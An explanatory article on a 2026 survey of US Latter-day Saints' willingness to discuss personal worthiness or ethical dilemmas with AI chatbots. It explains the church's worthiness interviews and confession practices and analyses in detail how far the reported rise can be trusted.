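# Latter-day Saints and confession to AI: the November 2026 study of nearly 1,800 US members

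## What do worthiness and confession mean to Latter-day Saints?

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is a Christian denomination based in Salt Lake City, Utah. Joseph Smith founded it in New York State in 1830, and it now reports more than 17 million members worldwide. Its members call themselves Latter-day Saints, though outsiders often call them Mormons. Their scriptures include the Bible, the Book of Mormon, and the Doctrine and Covenants, which consists mostly of Smith's revelations. Since 2024, church leaders have warned members against looking to artificial intelligence for spiritual guidance. Researchers at Brigham Young University–Idaho, which the church owns, and the University of Southern California surveyed nearly 1,800 US members in 2025 and 2026 to find out whether they were heeding the warnings. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against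 treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026), the share willing to "discuss my personal worthiness" with an AI chatbot rose from 17% to 29% in a year.

Latter-day Saints use "worthiness" to mean a member's standing under the church's moral and religious requirements, rather than self-esteem. Local leaders judge that standing partly by interview.

### Leaders and bishops

A president, whom members regard as a prophet, leads the church. Dallin H. Oaks was president at the time of the autumn conference covered in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Conference highlights* (2026). He and his counselors, Henry B. Eyring and D. Todd Christofferson, formed the First Presidency. The Quorum of the Twelve Apostles ranks next, and its members have given the best-known warnings about AI.

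Most members deal far more with their bishop, who leads a local congregation, or ward. The LDS Church compares his duties to those of a pastor, priest or rabbi, but he is unpaid and typically serves for about five years. Two counselors assist him, and he reports to a stake president, who oversees a group of neighboring wards. All of these leaders are men, because the church ordains only men to its priesthood.

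A bishop's authority comes from priesthood keys, the Latter-day Saint term for the right to direct how others use the priesthood in a given place. Members believe that only the church's president may exercise all the keys, while a bishop holds those for his own ward. The LDS Church's *7. The Bishopric* lists being a "common judge", a title from the Doctrine and Covenants, among the bishop's five principal responsibilities. The church also teaches that God gives him a gift of discernment so that he can understand a member's heart.

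The bishop's judgment has practical consequences. *31. Interviews and Other Meetings with Members* (2026), a chapter of the General Handbook, the LDS Church's published instructions for leaders and members, lists interviews that nobody else in the ward may conduct. Only the bishop can recommend someone as a full-time missionary, endorse a student who wants to enroll or stay at a church university, or authorize welfare money from the ward's offerings. Only he or the stake president above him can help a member repent of a serious sin.

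### The temple recommend interview

Latter-day Saints worship in meetinghouses on Sundays and go to temples for the church's most sacred rites. In the endowment, an adult makes covenants with God. In a sealing, spouses, or parents and children, enter a bond that they believe outlasts death. Members are also baptized in temples on behalf of people who have died. Nearly everyone aged eight or over needs a current temple recommend, a certificate of worthiness, to go inside, so a parent without one cannot watch a son or daughter marry there.

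Under the LDS Church's *26. Temple Recommends* (2026), a member first meets privately with the bishop or one of his counselors. Members can apply for a recommend from January of the year they turn 12, and they may bring a spouse, a parent or another adult to the interview. Before a first endowment or a temple marriage, the bishop normally conducts the interview himself, after checking the membership record for restrictions. If the member has lived in the ward for less than a year, the bishop or a counselor also contacts the previous bishop.

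The interviewer then asks a list of 16 questions. He may adapt them to the member's age and circumstances and explain what they mean, but he may not add or remove a requirement or present his own opinions as doctrine. He first asks whether the member believes in God, in the atonement of Jesus Christ, and in the "Restoration", the teaching that Christ's original church returned to earth through Joseph Smith. He then asks whether the member sustains the president, the apostles and local leaders, and whether the member promotes teachings contrary to the church's.

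Most of the remaining questions concern conduct. The member must obey the law of chastity, which forbids sexual relations outside a legal marriage between a man and a woman. Other questions cover behavior toward family, Sabbath observance, honesty, tithing (giving a tenth of one's income to the church) and the Word of Wisdom, a health code that rules out alcohol, tobacco, coffee, tea and illicit drugs. Adults must also be current on any obligations to a former spouse or to children. Those who have received the endowment are also asked whether they keep their temple covenants and wear the temple garment, a sacred undergarment.

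At the end of the interview, the leader asks members whether they have serious sins still to resolve with priesthood authorities, and then whether they consider themselves worthy to enter the temple. The procedure therefore depends heavily on self-report, and it asks members to judge their own worthiness before the leader does.

If the answers satisfy the interviewer, he issues the recommend. An endowed member then has a second interview, with a member of the stake presidency, who also signs the recommend. A teenager who wants only to take part in baptisms for the dead needs just one interview. Recommends expire, and endowed adults have customarily renewed theirs every two years. If the answers fall short, the leader withholds the recommend. A bishop cancels a current recommend if he concludes that the holder is not living by the standards. There is no fixed waiting period after a serious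 sin; the bishop and stake president decide when the member has genuinely repented.

Church leaders have used this vocabulary since at least 1975. *Prince's Research Excerpts* reproduces instructions for "conducting a worthiness interview" from the church's guide for bishops of that year, which extended many of the temple questions to interviews for baptism and missionary service. Leaders also use "worthiness" more loosely. When the church published the interview questions in October 2019, Russell M. Nelson, then its president, said that individual worthiness requires "a total conversion of mind and heart". A member who wants to discuss worthiness may therefore be thinking of a specific rule, or may be wondering whether he or she is a good enough person.

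### Confession and its consequences

Latter-day Saints confess every sin to God. Leaders cite Doctrine and Covenants 58:43, where repentant sinners are known by confessing their sins and forsaking them. For most sins, nobody else is involved except the people the sin has hurt. According to the LDS Church's *32. Repentance and Church Membership Councils* (2020), repentance for serious sins also includes confession to the bishop or stake president, who can then exercise his keys on the member's behalf. Leaders have strongly urged members to do this. *Confession in LDS Doctrine and Practice* quotes a 1993 plea from the church leader H. Burke Peterson to anyone with such a need to "go see your bishop before the sun sets tomorrow".

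The church defines a serious sin as a deliberate and major offense against the laws of God. It wrote its detailed lists for a narrower purpose, to guide leaders on when to convene a membership council, the church's disciplinary hearing. Murder, rape, child abuse, incest and plural marriage always require one. Adultery, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, theft and abortion may lead to one. Leaders do not normally hold councils over unpaid tithing, masturbation, breaches of the Word of Wisdom or most use of pornography. Bishops still counsel members about pornography, however, and may restrict their privileges because of it. Members can be unsure which sins they may settle with God alone.

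Once a member has confessed, the bishop should ask only enough to learn the nature, frequency and duration of the behavior and the member's attitude toward it. He encourages prayer, restitution and practical steps against temptation, and may suggest a therapist. The process often ends there. He can also restrict what the member does in church or, with the stake president's approval, hold a council. At the council, he and his two counselors hear the member, who may call approved witnesses but may not bring a lawyer. The council uses any confession the member has made, and the bishop decides the outcome.

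| Measure | Who imposes it | What the member loses | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal restrictions | Bishop or stake president, usually in private counseling | Privileges he selects, such as a church post, temple entry or the sacrament (the weekly bread and water) | Weeks or months, rarely more than a year; no entry on the membership record |
| Formal restrictions | Membership council | Temple entry, use of the priesthood, the sacrament, church posts, and talks or prayers in meetings | At least a year; entry on the record |
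| Withdrawal of membership | Membership council, at stake level for endowed members | All privileges of membership, including paying tithes and wearing the garment | At least a year, then readmission by baptism |

Until 2020 the church called the last of these excommunication. Deseret News reported the change, which Reyna I. Aburto, then a leader of the church's women's organization, explained as a way of stressing God's mercy. The same leaders who impose restrictions can lift them. A bishop ends informal restrictions when he sees enough progress, but ending formal ones requires another council and sometimes the First Presidency's approval.

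The church promises confidentiality, with exceptions. A bishop may not repeat a confession to his wife, and the duty continues after he leaves office. Leaders should not record interviews, and they destroy notes they no longer need. But a bishop may consult the stake president about a possible council, and must tell his successor if disciplinary action is pending. If he learns that someone from another ward may have taken part in the sin, he contacts that person's bishop. He may break confidence immediately to prevent life-threatening harm or serious injury. Where the law may require a report, as with child abuse, he calls a church help line for guidance. Some state laws also protect such confessions, as André (2026) reported from Arizona in *Church leaders not bound to report sexual abuse confessions*.

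A Latter-day Saint bishop guides a member's repentance and decides the member's standing in the church. Unlike a Catholic priest, he does not pronounce absolution, because his church teaches that Christ forgives the sin. Absolution is a distinct part of the Catholic rite that the Liturgy Office publishes for England and Wales, and the priest may never reveal what he has heard.

### Criticism of the interviews

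The strongest objections concern children. A bishop or counselor meets each teenager in the ward at least twice a year, and a 12-year-old who wants a recommend must answer the question about chastity. Critics object that a child may have to answer questions about sex while alone with a man who has no professional training. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Mormon church publicizes revised guidelines for youth interviews* (2018) described a grass-roots petition to end graphic questioning. Complaints continue. In LADbible's *Former Mormon describes explicit interviews children endured to prove their 'worthiness'* (2026), a man recalled that his childhood interview made him feel like "one of the worst people on planet Earth". One man's memory in a tabloid illustrates the kind of harm critics have in mind, but it cannot show how common such interviews are or were.

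In June 2018 the LDS Church's *First Presidency Releases New Guidelines for Interviewing Youth* allowed young people to invite a parent or another adult into their interviews. In a letter to local leaders, the church told bishops to share the topics and questions with families before the first interview. It also published the 13 questions for young people's recommends for the first time. The blog Wheat & Tares criticized the changes in *Updated guidelines for youth interviews* (2018), saying that nothing in the documents would stop "a curious bishop" from going over a teenager's sexual thoughts and conduct.

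Later editions of the handbook address part of that complaint. The church now tells bishops not to ask questions out of personal curiosity when counseling a repentant member, and tells those who meet with youth to make sure that talk of "moral cleanliness" does not encourage experimentation. Bringing an adult used to be optional, but under the 2026 edition a parent or another adult "must be present" whenever a young person meets a leader. However, the young person chooses whether that adult sits in or waits outside the room, where the adult cannot hear the questions. Scouting America has a stricter rule that leaders must hold any personal conference in view of other people. The chastity question also remains on the list for 12-year-olds, so how far an interviewer pursues it still depends a good deal on his judgment.

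### Discussing, asking and confessing

The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Mormon Land’: Should you confess your sins to A.I.?* (2026), a podcast episode with two of the researchers, mentions confession in its headline, but the survey items the newspaper quoted do not. Respondents judged whether it was appropriate to "discuss my personal worthiness" with a chatbot and to "receive advice on personal ethical dilemmas" from AI. To a Latter-day Saint, neither is the same as confessing.

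A member can talk about worthiness with anyone, such as a spouse or a friend. A member preparing for a recommend interview might go through the published questions with one of them.

Someone who asks for moral advice wants help with a choice. Bishops, parents, friends and therapists all give such advice, but the church tells its leaders to hold back from giving it and to help members find their own solutions.

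Members must confess serious sins to their bishop. Any other leader who hears such a confession, such as the president of the ward's women's organization, must refer the member to him. He can cancel a member's recommend or suspend the member from taking the sacrament, and he can later restore both privileges. A chatbot has no priesthood keys and no authority over anyone's membership, so a member who has confessed to one must still tell the bishop before the church will regard the repentance as complete. A respondent could approve of both uses in the survey and still intend to confess to the bishop.

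## What did the study ask, and what did it find?

The Salt Lake Tribune names two of the study's three co-authors: Matthew Miles, who teaches political science at BYU–Idaho, and Peter Cardon, who teaches business communication at the University of Southern California. They asked members about AI's place in worship and in society generally. The 2026 figures come from the newspaper's account of their work.

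### Who answered

The researchers collected 1,797 responses in three surveys. The polling firm Centiment ran one in fall 2025 and another in fall 2026, using an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. Students at BYU–Idaho ran the third in fall 2025, using a snowball sample, in which participants or helpers recruit people they know. The students did not repeat their survey in 2026, so that year's responses come only from Centiment. Because the total covers both years, each year's percentages are based on fewer than 1,797 responses.

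The researchers counted anyone who identified as a member, including people who rarely attend and people who hold a temple recommend. The Salt Lake Tribune reports activity rates for different types of member, which imply that about half the sample considered themselves "very active" in the church.

Deseret News (2025), a newspaper that the church owns, reported that Miles and Cardon had pulled the first year's Latter-day Saint responses from a larger sample of Americans. The researchers may therefore also have answers from people of other faiths and of no faith, at least to the questions that make sense outside the church.

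### The first results

Miles and Cardon first presented their findings on November 4, 2025, at Organized Intelligence, a two-day conference at the Church Office Building in Salt Lake City. Faith Matters' *Join us for Organized Intelligence* advertised the "first ever national survey of Latter-day Saint attitudes on AI".

Faith Matters, a nonprofit that encourages conversation about religion and modern life, hosted the event with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The schedule in Faith Matters' *Organized Intelligence* listed the session as the "OI Survey", after the conference's initials, on the invitation-only first day. The apostle Gerrit W. Gong gave the keynote the next day, which was open to the public. Medlir Mema, who founded the initiative, told TechBuzz (2025) that "ultimately, we all want to influence the conversation".

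The presentation sorted members into three types: Silicon Saints, who use AI in their faith life; Compartmentalizers, who use it but mostly keep it apart from their faith; and Spiritual Skeptics, who have deeper concerns about it. Deseret News gave most of the results as ranges across those types:

| Use of AI, or worry about it | Share agreeing in 2025, from lowest type to highest |
|---|---|
| Appropriate for family history | About three-quarters in every type |
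| Appropriate for gospel study | 50% to 88% |
| Appropriate for preparing a talk or lesson | 48% to 80% |
| Appropriate as a coach to support spiritual growth | 19% to 69% |
| Worried that AI gives inaccurate information | At least 75% in every type |

Members of every type were comfortable letting AI help with family history, the genealogical research that supplies names for baptisms for the dead. They were much more divided over using AI as a spiritual coach, the listed use closest to a bishop's counseling. The newspaper's report of the conference did not mention the question about worthiness.

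Another speaker, Josh Coates, runs the B.H. Roberts Foundation and created LDSBot, a chatbot that answers questions about the church from its handbook, scriptures and leaders' sermons. He said a couple of hundred thousand people had held 900,000 conversations with it. One user who wanted to serve a mission asked whether it was enough to hope, rather than know, that God was real.

A bishop would normally take up that question in a missionary interview. Coates thought such users wanted a safe place to get a preliminary answer before they spoke to a leader. He built the tool and picked the examples, so they cannot show how often this happens, but they illustrate what a member might mean by discussing worthiness with a chatbot.

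### What changed in a year

The 2026 wave allowed the researchers to compare two years. The Salt Lake Tribune reported these results for the whole sample:

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Discuss my personal worthiness" with a chatbot | 17% | 29% |
| "Receive advice on personal ethical dilemmas" | About 25% | 42% |
| Write a church talk | 64% | Slightly lower |

Ordinary members give the talks at Sunday services, so most of them will at some point face the task in the last item. In 2025 they were far more comfortable with AI writing a talk than with discussing their own conduct with it. The gap is still wide, but it has narrowed as approval of AI-written talks fell and approval of discussing worthiness with AI rose by 12 percentage points, or about 70% of its starting level. Approval of ethical advice from AI rose by about 17 points. Even so, roughly seven in ten respondents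 in 2026 did not endorse talking to a chatbot about their worthiness.

The newspaper describes the 29% as members "willing" to have that conversation, but it says respondents deemed using AI for ethical advice "appropriate". The two quoted phrases have the same form, so they may come from a single list of uses that respondents rated one by one. If so, the 29% consider the conversation acceptable, but some of them may not want to have it themselves.

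Over the same period, the share of members worried that people would use AI to impersonate others fell by 10 points. Concern about bias fell by 11 points, and concern about accuracy by 13. These are large drops for one year, but concern about accuracy started very high. If the 13-point drop is for the same question that Miles and Cardon reported at the conference, where at least 75% of every type was worried, more than 60% of members were still worried in 2026.

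### Data centers

The researchers also studied members' views of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. The church has a financial interest in the industry. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A new data center could be coming to LDS Church property* (2026) reports that officials in Cottle County, Texas, cleared the church in November to lease more than 3,700 acres of ranchland to a data center developer. Another company wants to build on church-owned land in West Valley City, Utah, and the church has invested heavily in the chipmaker Nvidia. Among the wider public, *New poll* (Bowers, 2026) describes strong opposition to data centers both in Utah and nationally, with many people unmoved by arguments about jobs and national security. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that opinion had worsened since January, although many people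 were unsure or knew little about the subject. Those polls concern a different population and a different question from the worthiness item, but they are a reason not to assume that members who are growing more comfortable with chatbots also approve of the AI industry.

### How the authors read the results

Miles and Cardon said on the *Mormon Land* podcast in late November 2026 that church leaders are struggling to influence how members behave around AI, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's summary. In its article on the study, the newspaper wrote that Gong and his colleagues face "heavy cultural headwinds".

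The timing gives this reading some support. Approval of discussing worthiness with a chatbot rose between the two waves, even though in that time the church added advice about AI to its General Handbook and Gong released a June 2026 video urging anyone tempted to confide more in a chatbot than in "a parent, leader or friend" to reach out to a real person.

But two surveys a year apart cannot show what members would have thought without the warnings; approval might have risen further. The published figures also do not separate members who had heard the warnings from those who had not, so if the warnings failed, the figures cannot show whether members rejected them or never heard them.

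The result for talks also complicates the study's conclusion. Leaders have been especially specific about this use: Gong urged members in August 2025 not to have AI write their talks, and the handbook later discouraged letting it replace the work of preparing them. Talk-writing is also the only one of the three uses for which approval did not rise. The advice may have held approval back, or approval, at 64%, may have had less room to grow than it did for the other two uses. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it remains possible that leaders have more influence when they name a particular practice. Still, 64% is high approval for something an apostle had just asked members not to do.

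The Tribune suggests that members become less suspicious of AI as they grow more familiar with it. That fits the figures, though members may also have worried less because the chatbots they used were making fewer mistakes. Falling worry can explain only part of the rise in approval, because many members approved of AI in a spiritual role while still worrying about it. In the 2025 results, 69% of Silicon Saints approved of an AI coach for spiritual growth and at least 75% feared that AI gives inaccurate information, so at least 44% held both views.

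## How far can the reported rise be trusted?

Miles and Cardon compared answers from two different years, so the 12-point rise in approval of discussing worthiness with a chatbot may partly reflect chance or differences in who answered each time.

### How much could be chance?

Even if opinion had stood still, two samples of Latter-day Saints would rarely produce exactly the same percentage. The standard error estimates the typical size of such accidental differences. For two separate samples, the formula is:

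SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who approved in 2025 and 2026, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who answered. The 1,797 responses average about 900 a year, so assuming only 500 a year makes the test stricter:

√[(0.17 × 0.83)/500 + (0.29 × 0.71)/500] ≈ 0.026

The standard error is therefore about 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the result, so the interval for the rise is roughly 7 to 17 points. If the 1,797 responses split evenly between the years, the interval narrows to 8 to 16 points. The interval would include zero only if each year had fewer than about 93 respondents, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise.

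The 17-point rise for ethical advice is also larger than its margin of error, as are the falls of 10, 11 and 13 points in members' concerns about AI. With 500 people a year, the margin on any change is at most about 6 points. The slight dip in approval of AI-written talks is within the margin, so opinion on talks may not have changed.

But the formula assumes that the researchers drew members at random and that each person answered independently. Neither Centiment's opt-in panel nor the students' snowball survey works that way. Some pollsters calculate a margin for online panels anyway. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of 3.2 points for 1,200 churchgoers from a pre-recruited panel, where the simple formula gives 2.8. The larger figure allows for weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample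 matches the population. Lifeway calls this the sampling error "from the panel", and it doesn't cover any difference between people who join panels and other churchgoers.

A snowball sample has a still wider margin of error, because one student's friends and relatives tend to resemble each other. If each student recruited ten people whose answers had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 times as large, and 500 responses would give only as much precision as about 263 independent ones. To show how much of the rise could be chance, the researchers would need to publish the size of each wave and margins of error that account for weighting and for the similarity among each student's recruits.

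### The survey that ran only once

The students collected responses in 2025 but not in 2026. If the 2025 figure of 17% includes the people they recruited, the two years' samples were recruited differently, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the students' recruits supplied half of the 2025 responses. If 10% of them approved of discussing worthiness with a chatbot and 24% of the Centiment panel did, the combined figure would be 17%. Approval within the panel would then have risen from 24% to 29%, or 5 points instead of 12. With 250 panel members in 2025 and 500 in 2026, the margin of error on that rise would be nearly 7 points, so chance could explain it.

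Other invented figures give very different answers, although all of them fit the published 17% and 29%:

| Students' share of 2025 responses | Approval among their recruits | Approval in the 2025 panel | Rise within the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 19% | 10 points |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 5 points |
| 50% | 17% | 17% | 12 points |
| 50% | 24% | 10% | 19 points |

The students' survey may have inflated the rise, but it is much harder to believe that it created all of it. For the panel's approval to have been 29% in both years, the students would have had to supply at least 41% of the 2025 responses. If they supplied exactly 41%, none of their recruits could have approved, and if they supplied half, only 5% of their recruits could have approved.

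The reported rise could also be too small. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that the members keenest on AI tend to be young and active in the church. If the students mostly recruited friends at BYU–Idaho, they probably raised the 2025 figure and hid part of the rise. If they recruited parents and grandparents, they may have lowered it. The newspaper also reports that the group called Spiritual Skeptics, many of them baby boomers, shrank noticeably between the two waves. Older members may have warmed to AI, or the 2026 survey may have reached fewer of the doubtful ones.

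It is unclear whether the researchers compared the two Centiment waves alone or weighted the responses to make the years comparable. The Tribune reports the trends for "the entire pool of respondents", which could mean that the figures include the students' recruits, or only that they combine the three types of member the article had just described separately.

Even the two Centiment waves may differ, because the first year's answers came from the larger survey of Americans that Deseret News described. If Centiment specifically recruited Latter-day Saints in 2026, it may have attracted people with a stronger interest in the church, or people who claimed membership to qualify.

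Miles and Cardon could account for mixed recruitment as another study did. *Latter-day Saint Spiritual Seismology and Family Foundations of Youth Development Methods*, an appendix published by BYU Studies, describes a family study that found too few Latter-day Saints in Southern California by random selection. Its researchers also emailed people from a BYU alumni list, then controlled for each participant's source in their analysis. For the AI study, comparing only the Centiment waves, adjusted for age and church activity, would answer most of this objection. If approval within the panel also rose by about 12 points, the reported rise would not depend on the students' survey.

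### Careless, false and automated answers

Companies that run opt-in panels invite panel members to surveys by email, usually for a small reward, and may set quotas, such as a target number of women or of people over 65. The BYU Studies appendix describes the Spiritual Seismology Survey, which the survey company Qualtrics ran in 2025. Participants typically earned points they could exchange for cash or gift cards, and the quotas for age, gender, race and education matched census figures for US adults. A sample that meets such quotas can include the right number of young people who are still not typical of their age group. Because the quotas match the country as a whole, they also do not guarantee the right mix of Latter-day Saints.

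Rewards also attract people who click through without reading. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter, 2024) describes a test in which an opt-in survey asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said they were, when the true share is close to zero.

False answers are a particular problem in surveys of small groups. Suppose that 2 of every 100 panel members are Latter-day Saints, and that 1 in 100 of the others ticks the same box by mistake or at random. About a third of the apparent Latter-day Saints would then belong to another religion or none.

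AI is a newer problem for online surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of participants on one research platform said they had used AI to help them write survey answers. People have less reason to seek help with ticking a box. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a program that completes whole surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch inattentive people and bots. His experiment shows that automated fraud is possible, but it didn't measure how common such fraud is in Centiment's panel.

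The Spiritual Seismology Survey dropped respondents who failed several quality checks, including those for answering too fast, contradicting themselves and giving the same answer to every item in a list. Such checks catch careless people more reliably than they catch a program like Westwood's.

Bad answers could create a false rise only if they became more common between 2025 and 2026. That possibility is worth taking seriously because people who answer at random pull every result toward the middle, and each of the study's results with a published starting level moved that way. Approval of discussing worthiness and of ethical advice rose from low levels, concern about accuracy fell from a high level, and approval of AI-written talks slipped from 64%.

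Random answers do not fit the sizes of the changes well, however. If some respondents in 2026 had chosen between approval and disapproval at random, with even odds, and everyone else had answered as in 2025, the random group would have to be 36% of the sample to lift approval of discussing worthiness from 17% to 29%, and 68% to lift approval of ethical advice from 25% to 42%. Even at 36%, approval of AI-written talks would have fallen by about 5 points, but the Tribune describes it as essentially steady. Random answers could account for part of the rise, but they could account for a large part only if the 2026 sample was very bad. Respondents who agree with everything are no better an explanation, because they would also have reported more worry about AI.

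The researchers could test for this by comparing results with and without suspect respondents, and by publishing how many they removed each year. A few questions that members find easy and other people do not, such as how a ward works, would help identify people who falsely claim to be members.

### How other surveys reach Latter-day Saints

Latter-day Saints are a small share of Americans, so a random survey of the public must be very large to include many of them. Even the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study, among the most respected surveys of American religion, included only 565 in its 2023–24 round. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Active Latter-day Saints increasingly abandoning orthodox views* describes how the data scientist Alex Bass added the 2007 and 2014 rounds to reach 1,810. Bass still called the resulting account of types of member "exploratory rather than definitive",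 but was "quite confident" of the overall trend.

To reach more members, Josh Coates's B.H. Roberts Foundation sent nearly 80,000 postcards in 2023 to randomly chosen households in counties where Latter-day Saints made up at least 15% of the population. It also advertised on Facebook and Instagram. Coates and Stephen Cranney wrote in Deseret News that the postcards and ads produced 3,865 valid responses, about half of them from the postcards. That is roughly one response for every 40 cards.

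The B. H. Roberts Foundation's methods report lists unsolicited respondents as a third source of data. Coates and Cranney say they removed responses that came by word of mouth to keep the sample representative. They also argue that snowball surveys, even large ones, lack the statistical validity to support many conclusions about Latter-day Saints.

| Survey | How it found people | Latter-day Saints who answered |
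|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2011 | Telephone | 1,019 |
| Jana Riess and Benjamin Knoll, 2016 | Internet panel, with some phone interviews | 1,156, plus 540 former members |
| B.H. Roberts Foundation, 2023 | Postcards to random households, and social media ads | 2,625, plus 1,183 former members |
| Pew, 2023–24 | Random sample of US adults | 565 |
| Spiritual Seismology Survey, 2025 | Opt-in panel with quotas | About 880, plus about 780 former members |
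| Miles and Cardon, 2025–26 | Opt-in panel in both years, and students' contacts in 2025 | 1,797 across both years |

Pew selected people at random, so its sample is the most likely to represent members nationally, but 565 members are too few for detailed comparisons, such as between young and old members. The postcard survey reached more members but covered only areas where 37% of American Latter-day Saints live. The Spiritual Seismology Survey questioned 100,741 adults and found fewer than 900 current members. By comparison, the November 2026 study's sample of 1,797 is respectable, and an opt-in panel is an understandable choice for a small team.

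Miles and Cardon's sample may have too few committed members. About half of their respondents called themselves "very active", whereas older surveys found higher rates of weekly church attendance. In the foundation's survey, 71% of members in the heavily Latter-day Saint counties and 65% of those elsewhere said they attended weekly. The Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, found 69% in 2022. The two questions differ, however, and someone who attends every week may not claim to be very active. Because the study found that active members were more open to AI, a sample with too few of them would understate approval. Asking about weekly attendance in the same words as the other surveys would show whether the sample needs correcting.

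### Signs that opinion did change

According to the Tribune, the researchers put the same statements to members in both years. Keeping the wording the same matters because small changes can shift answers by several points.

Approval of both personal uses also rose, and all three worries fell. The agreement among these five results is weaker support than it may seem, because the same people answered all of the questions. A 2026 sample with more AI enthusiasts would have shifted all five results in this way even if no member had changed their mind.

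The steady result for talks is more useful. In 2025, approval of an AI coach for spiritual growth varied by 50 points between the three types of member, and approval of AI for preparing a talk or lesson varied by 32. If the 2026 sample had just contained more enthusiasts and fewer skeptics, enough to raise approval of a coach by 12 points, approval of help with talks should have risen by about 8. Approval of AI-written talks did not rise. The comparison is rough, because a coach is only a stand-in for discussing worthiness, and the church's advice about talks may have kept approval of AI-written talks from rising. Still, it suggests that the rise did not come only from surveying more people who like AI.

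National polls give the reported rise mixed support. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more, which makes it plausible that Latter-day Saints were finding more uses for it too, but it also found that opinions of AI had worsened. According to the Pew Research Center, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in daily life in 2025, up from 37% in 2021, whereas the Latter-day Saint study found concern falling. These findings don't strictly conflict, because a person can trust a chatbot's answers more and still fear what AI will do to jobs, but the difference makes it more important to rule out a change in the sample.

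The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how researchers can do that. The center asked 1,330 US adults a set of core questions in February and March 2026, then asked 1,320 the same questions in June and July. Both groups came from a probability-based panel, whose organizers choose people at random and invite them to join. The center published the full weighted answers from both waves, broken down by age, party and use of AI. A Latter-day Saint survey of that kind would be expensive, but a third Centiment wave in 2027, recruited the same way as in 2026, would be a cheaper test of whether the trend is real.

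### From "appropriate" to "confess"

Even if the 29% were measured perfectly, it would not be the share of members who confess to chatbots. The Salt Lake Tribune asked in a podcast headline about confessing sins to AI, and added that some Latter-day Saints say yes. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) used nearly the same words, but its subheading mentioned only "personal ethical questions", which is closer to what the researchers asked.

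Members who approve of discussing worthiness with a chatbot do not necessarily do it, and those who do may only be asking what the temple recommend questions mean or working out how to tell the bishop about a sin. The headlines apply only to members who tell a chatbot what they did wrong and regard that as a confession, and the study's published results do not include a count of these members.

Evidence about actual use suggests the number could be far below 29%. In *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, DeRose (2026) describes the Americans who turn to AI for religious purposes as "a small but devoted group". Coates told the 2025 conference that 78% of LDSBot queries concerned doctrine, theology or scripture, 17% talks and lessons, and 11% church administration or policy, with some queries counted in more than one category. Confession was not among the top categories.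 But LDSBot exists to answer questions about the church, and a member with something to confess might prefer a general chatbot with no connection to the church.

The 29% figure is not an upper limit either. People sometimes do things they consider inappropriate, especially when they are ashamed and alone, and a member might tell a chatbot about a sin while believing that the bishop should have heard it first. A future survey could ask whether respondents had, in the past year, told a chatbot about something they thought might affect their standing in the church and, if so, whether they had also told their bishop.

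## Which members are most open to it, and why?

In 2026, 29% of members approved of discussing worthiness with a chatbot, but that figure is an average across members who feel very differently about AI. Miles and Cardon's three types are the best guide to those differences.

### The three types

Silicon Saints tend to be young, have few qualms about AI and use it freely in their religious lives. Compartmentalizers, the group spread most evenly across ages, also use AI often but keep it within "clear boundaries" much like those church leaders have set. Spiritual Skeptics, many of them baby boomers, avoid AI in every part of life.

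| Type | Share of members | "Very active" in the church | Approved of an AI coach for spiritual growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Saints | About a third | Nearly 60% | 69% |
| Compartmentalizers | About 45% | 49% | 30% |
| Spiritual Skeptics | About a quarter | 40% | 19% |

The coaching figures come from Deseret News and the rest from The Salt Lake Tribune, whose rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Those shares appear to combine both years. The skeptic group shrank noticeably between the two waves and the Silicon Saints seem to be growing, so the 2026 respondents alone probably included a larger share of Silicon Saints and a smaller share of skeptics than the table shows.

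It is unclear how Miles and Cardon sorted members into types, or which questions they used to do it. They may have set a rule in advance, such as counting anyone who approves of four or more religious uses as a Silicon Saint, or they may have had a computer group people with similar answers and then named the groups. If approval of a spiritual coach helped decide who counted as a Silicon Saint, the 69% partly reflects that definition. The activity figures are more informative, unless the researchers also sorted people by activity.

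Even Silicon Saints are probably more hesitant about worthiness than about coaching. In 2025, 17% of all respondents approved of discussing worthiness with a chatbot. If Silicon Saints were already a third of members that year, at most about half of them could have approved, even if nobody else did. They would have had to be less than a quarter of members for their approval to match the 69% who accepted a coach. By 2026, overall approval had reached 29%, so a large majority of Silicon Saints could have approved.

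### Are active members really more open?

The Tribune reports that respondents who were more active in the church were more likely to embrace AI fully, including in their spiritual lives. This is surprising because very active members presumably hear the most from the apostles who warn against it.

Silicon Saints make up about 38% of very active members and 26% of other members. The published percentages give the share of each type that is very active, so these figures had to be calculated. If the three types' shares of the membership are scaled to add up to 100%, every 1,000 members would include 323 Silicon Saints, 435 Compartmentalizers and 242 Spiritual Skeptics. About 194 of the Silicon Saints, 213 of the Compartmentalizers and 97 of the skeptics would be very active, for a total of 504. Silicon Saints would therefore be 194 of the 504 very active members and 129 of the other 496.

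| Type | Among very active members | Among all other members |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Saints | 38% | 26% |
| Compartmentalizers | 42% | 45% |
| Spiritual Skeptics | 19% | 29% |

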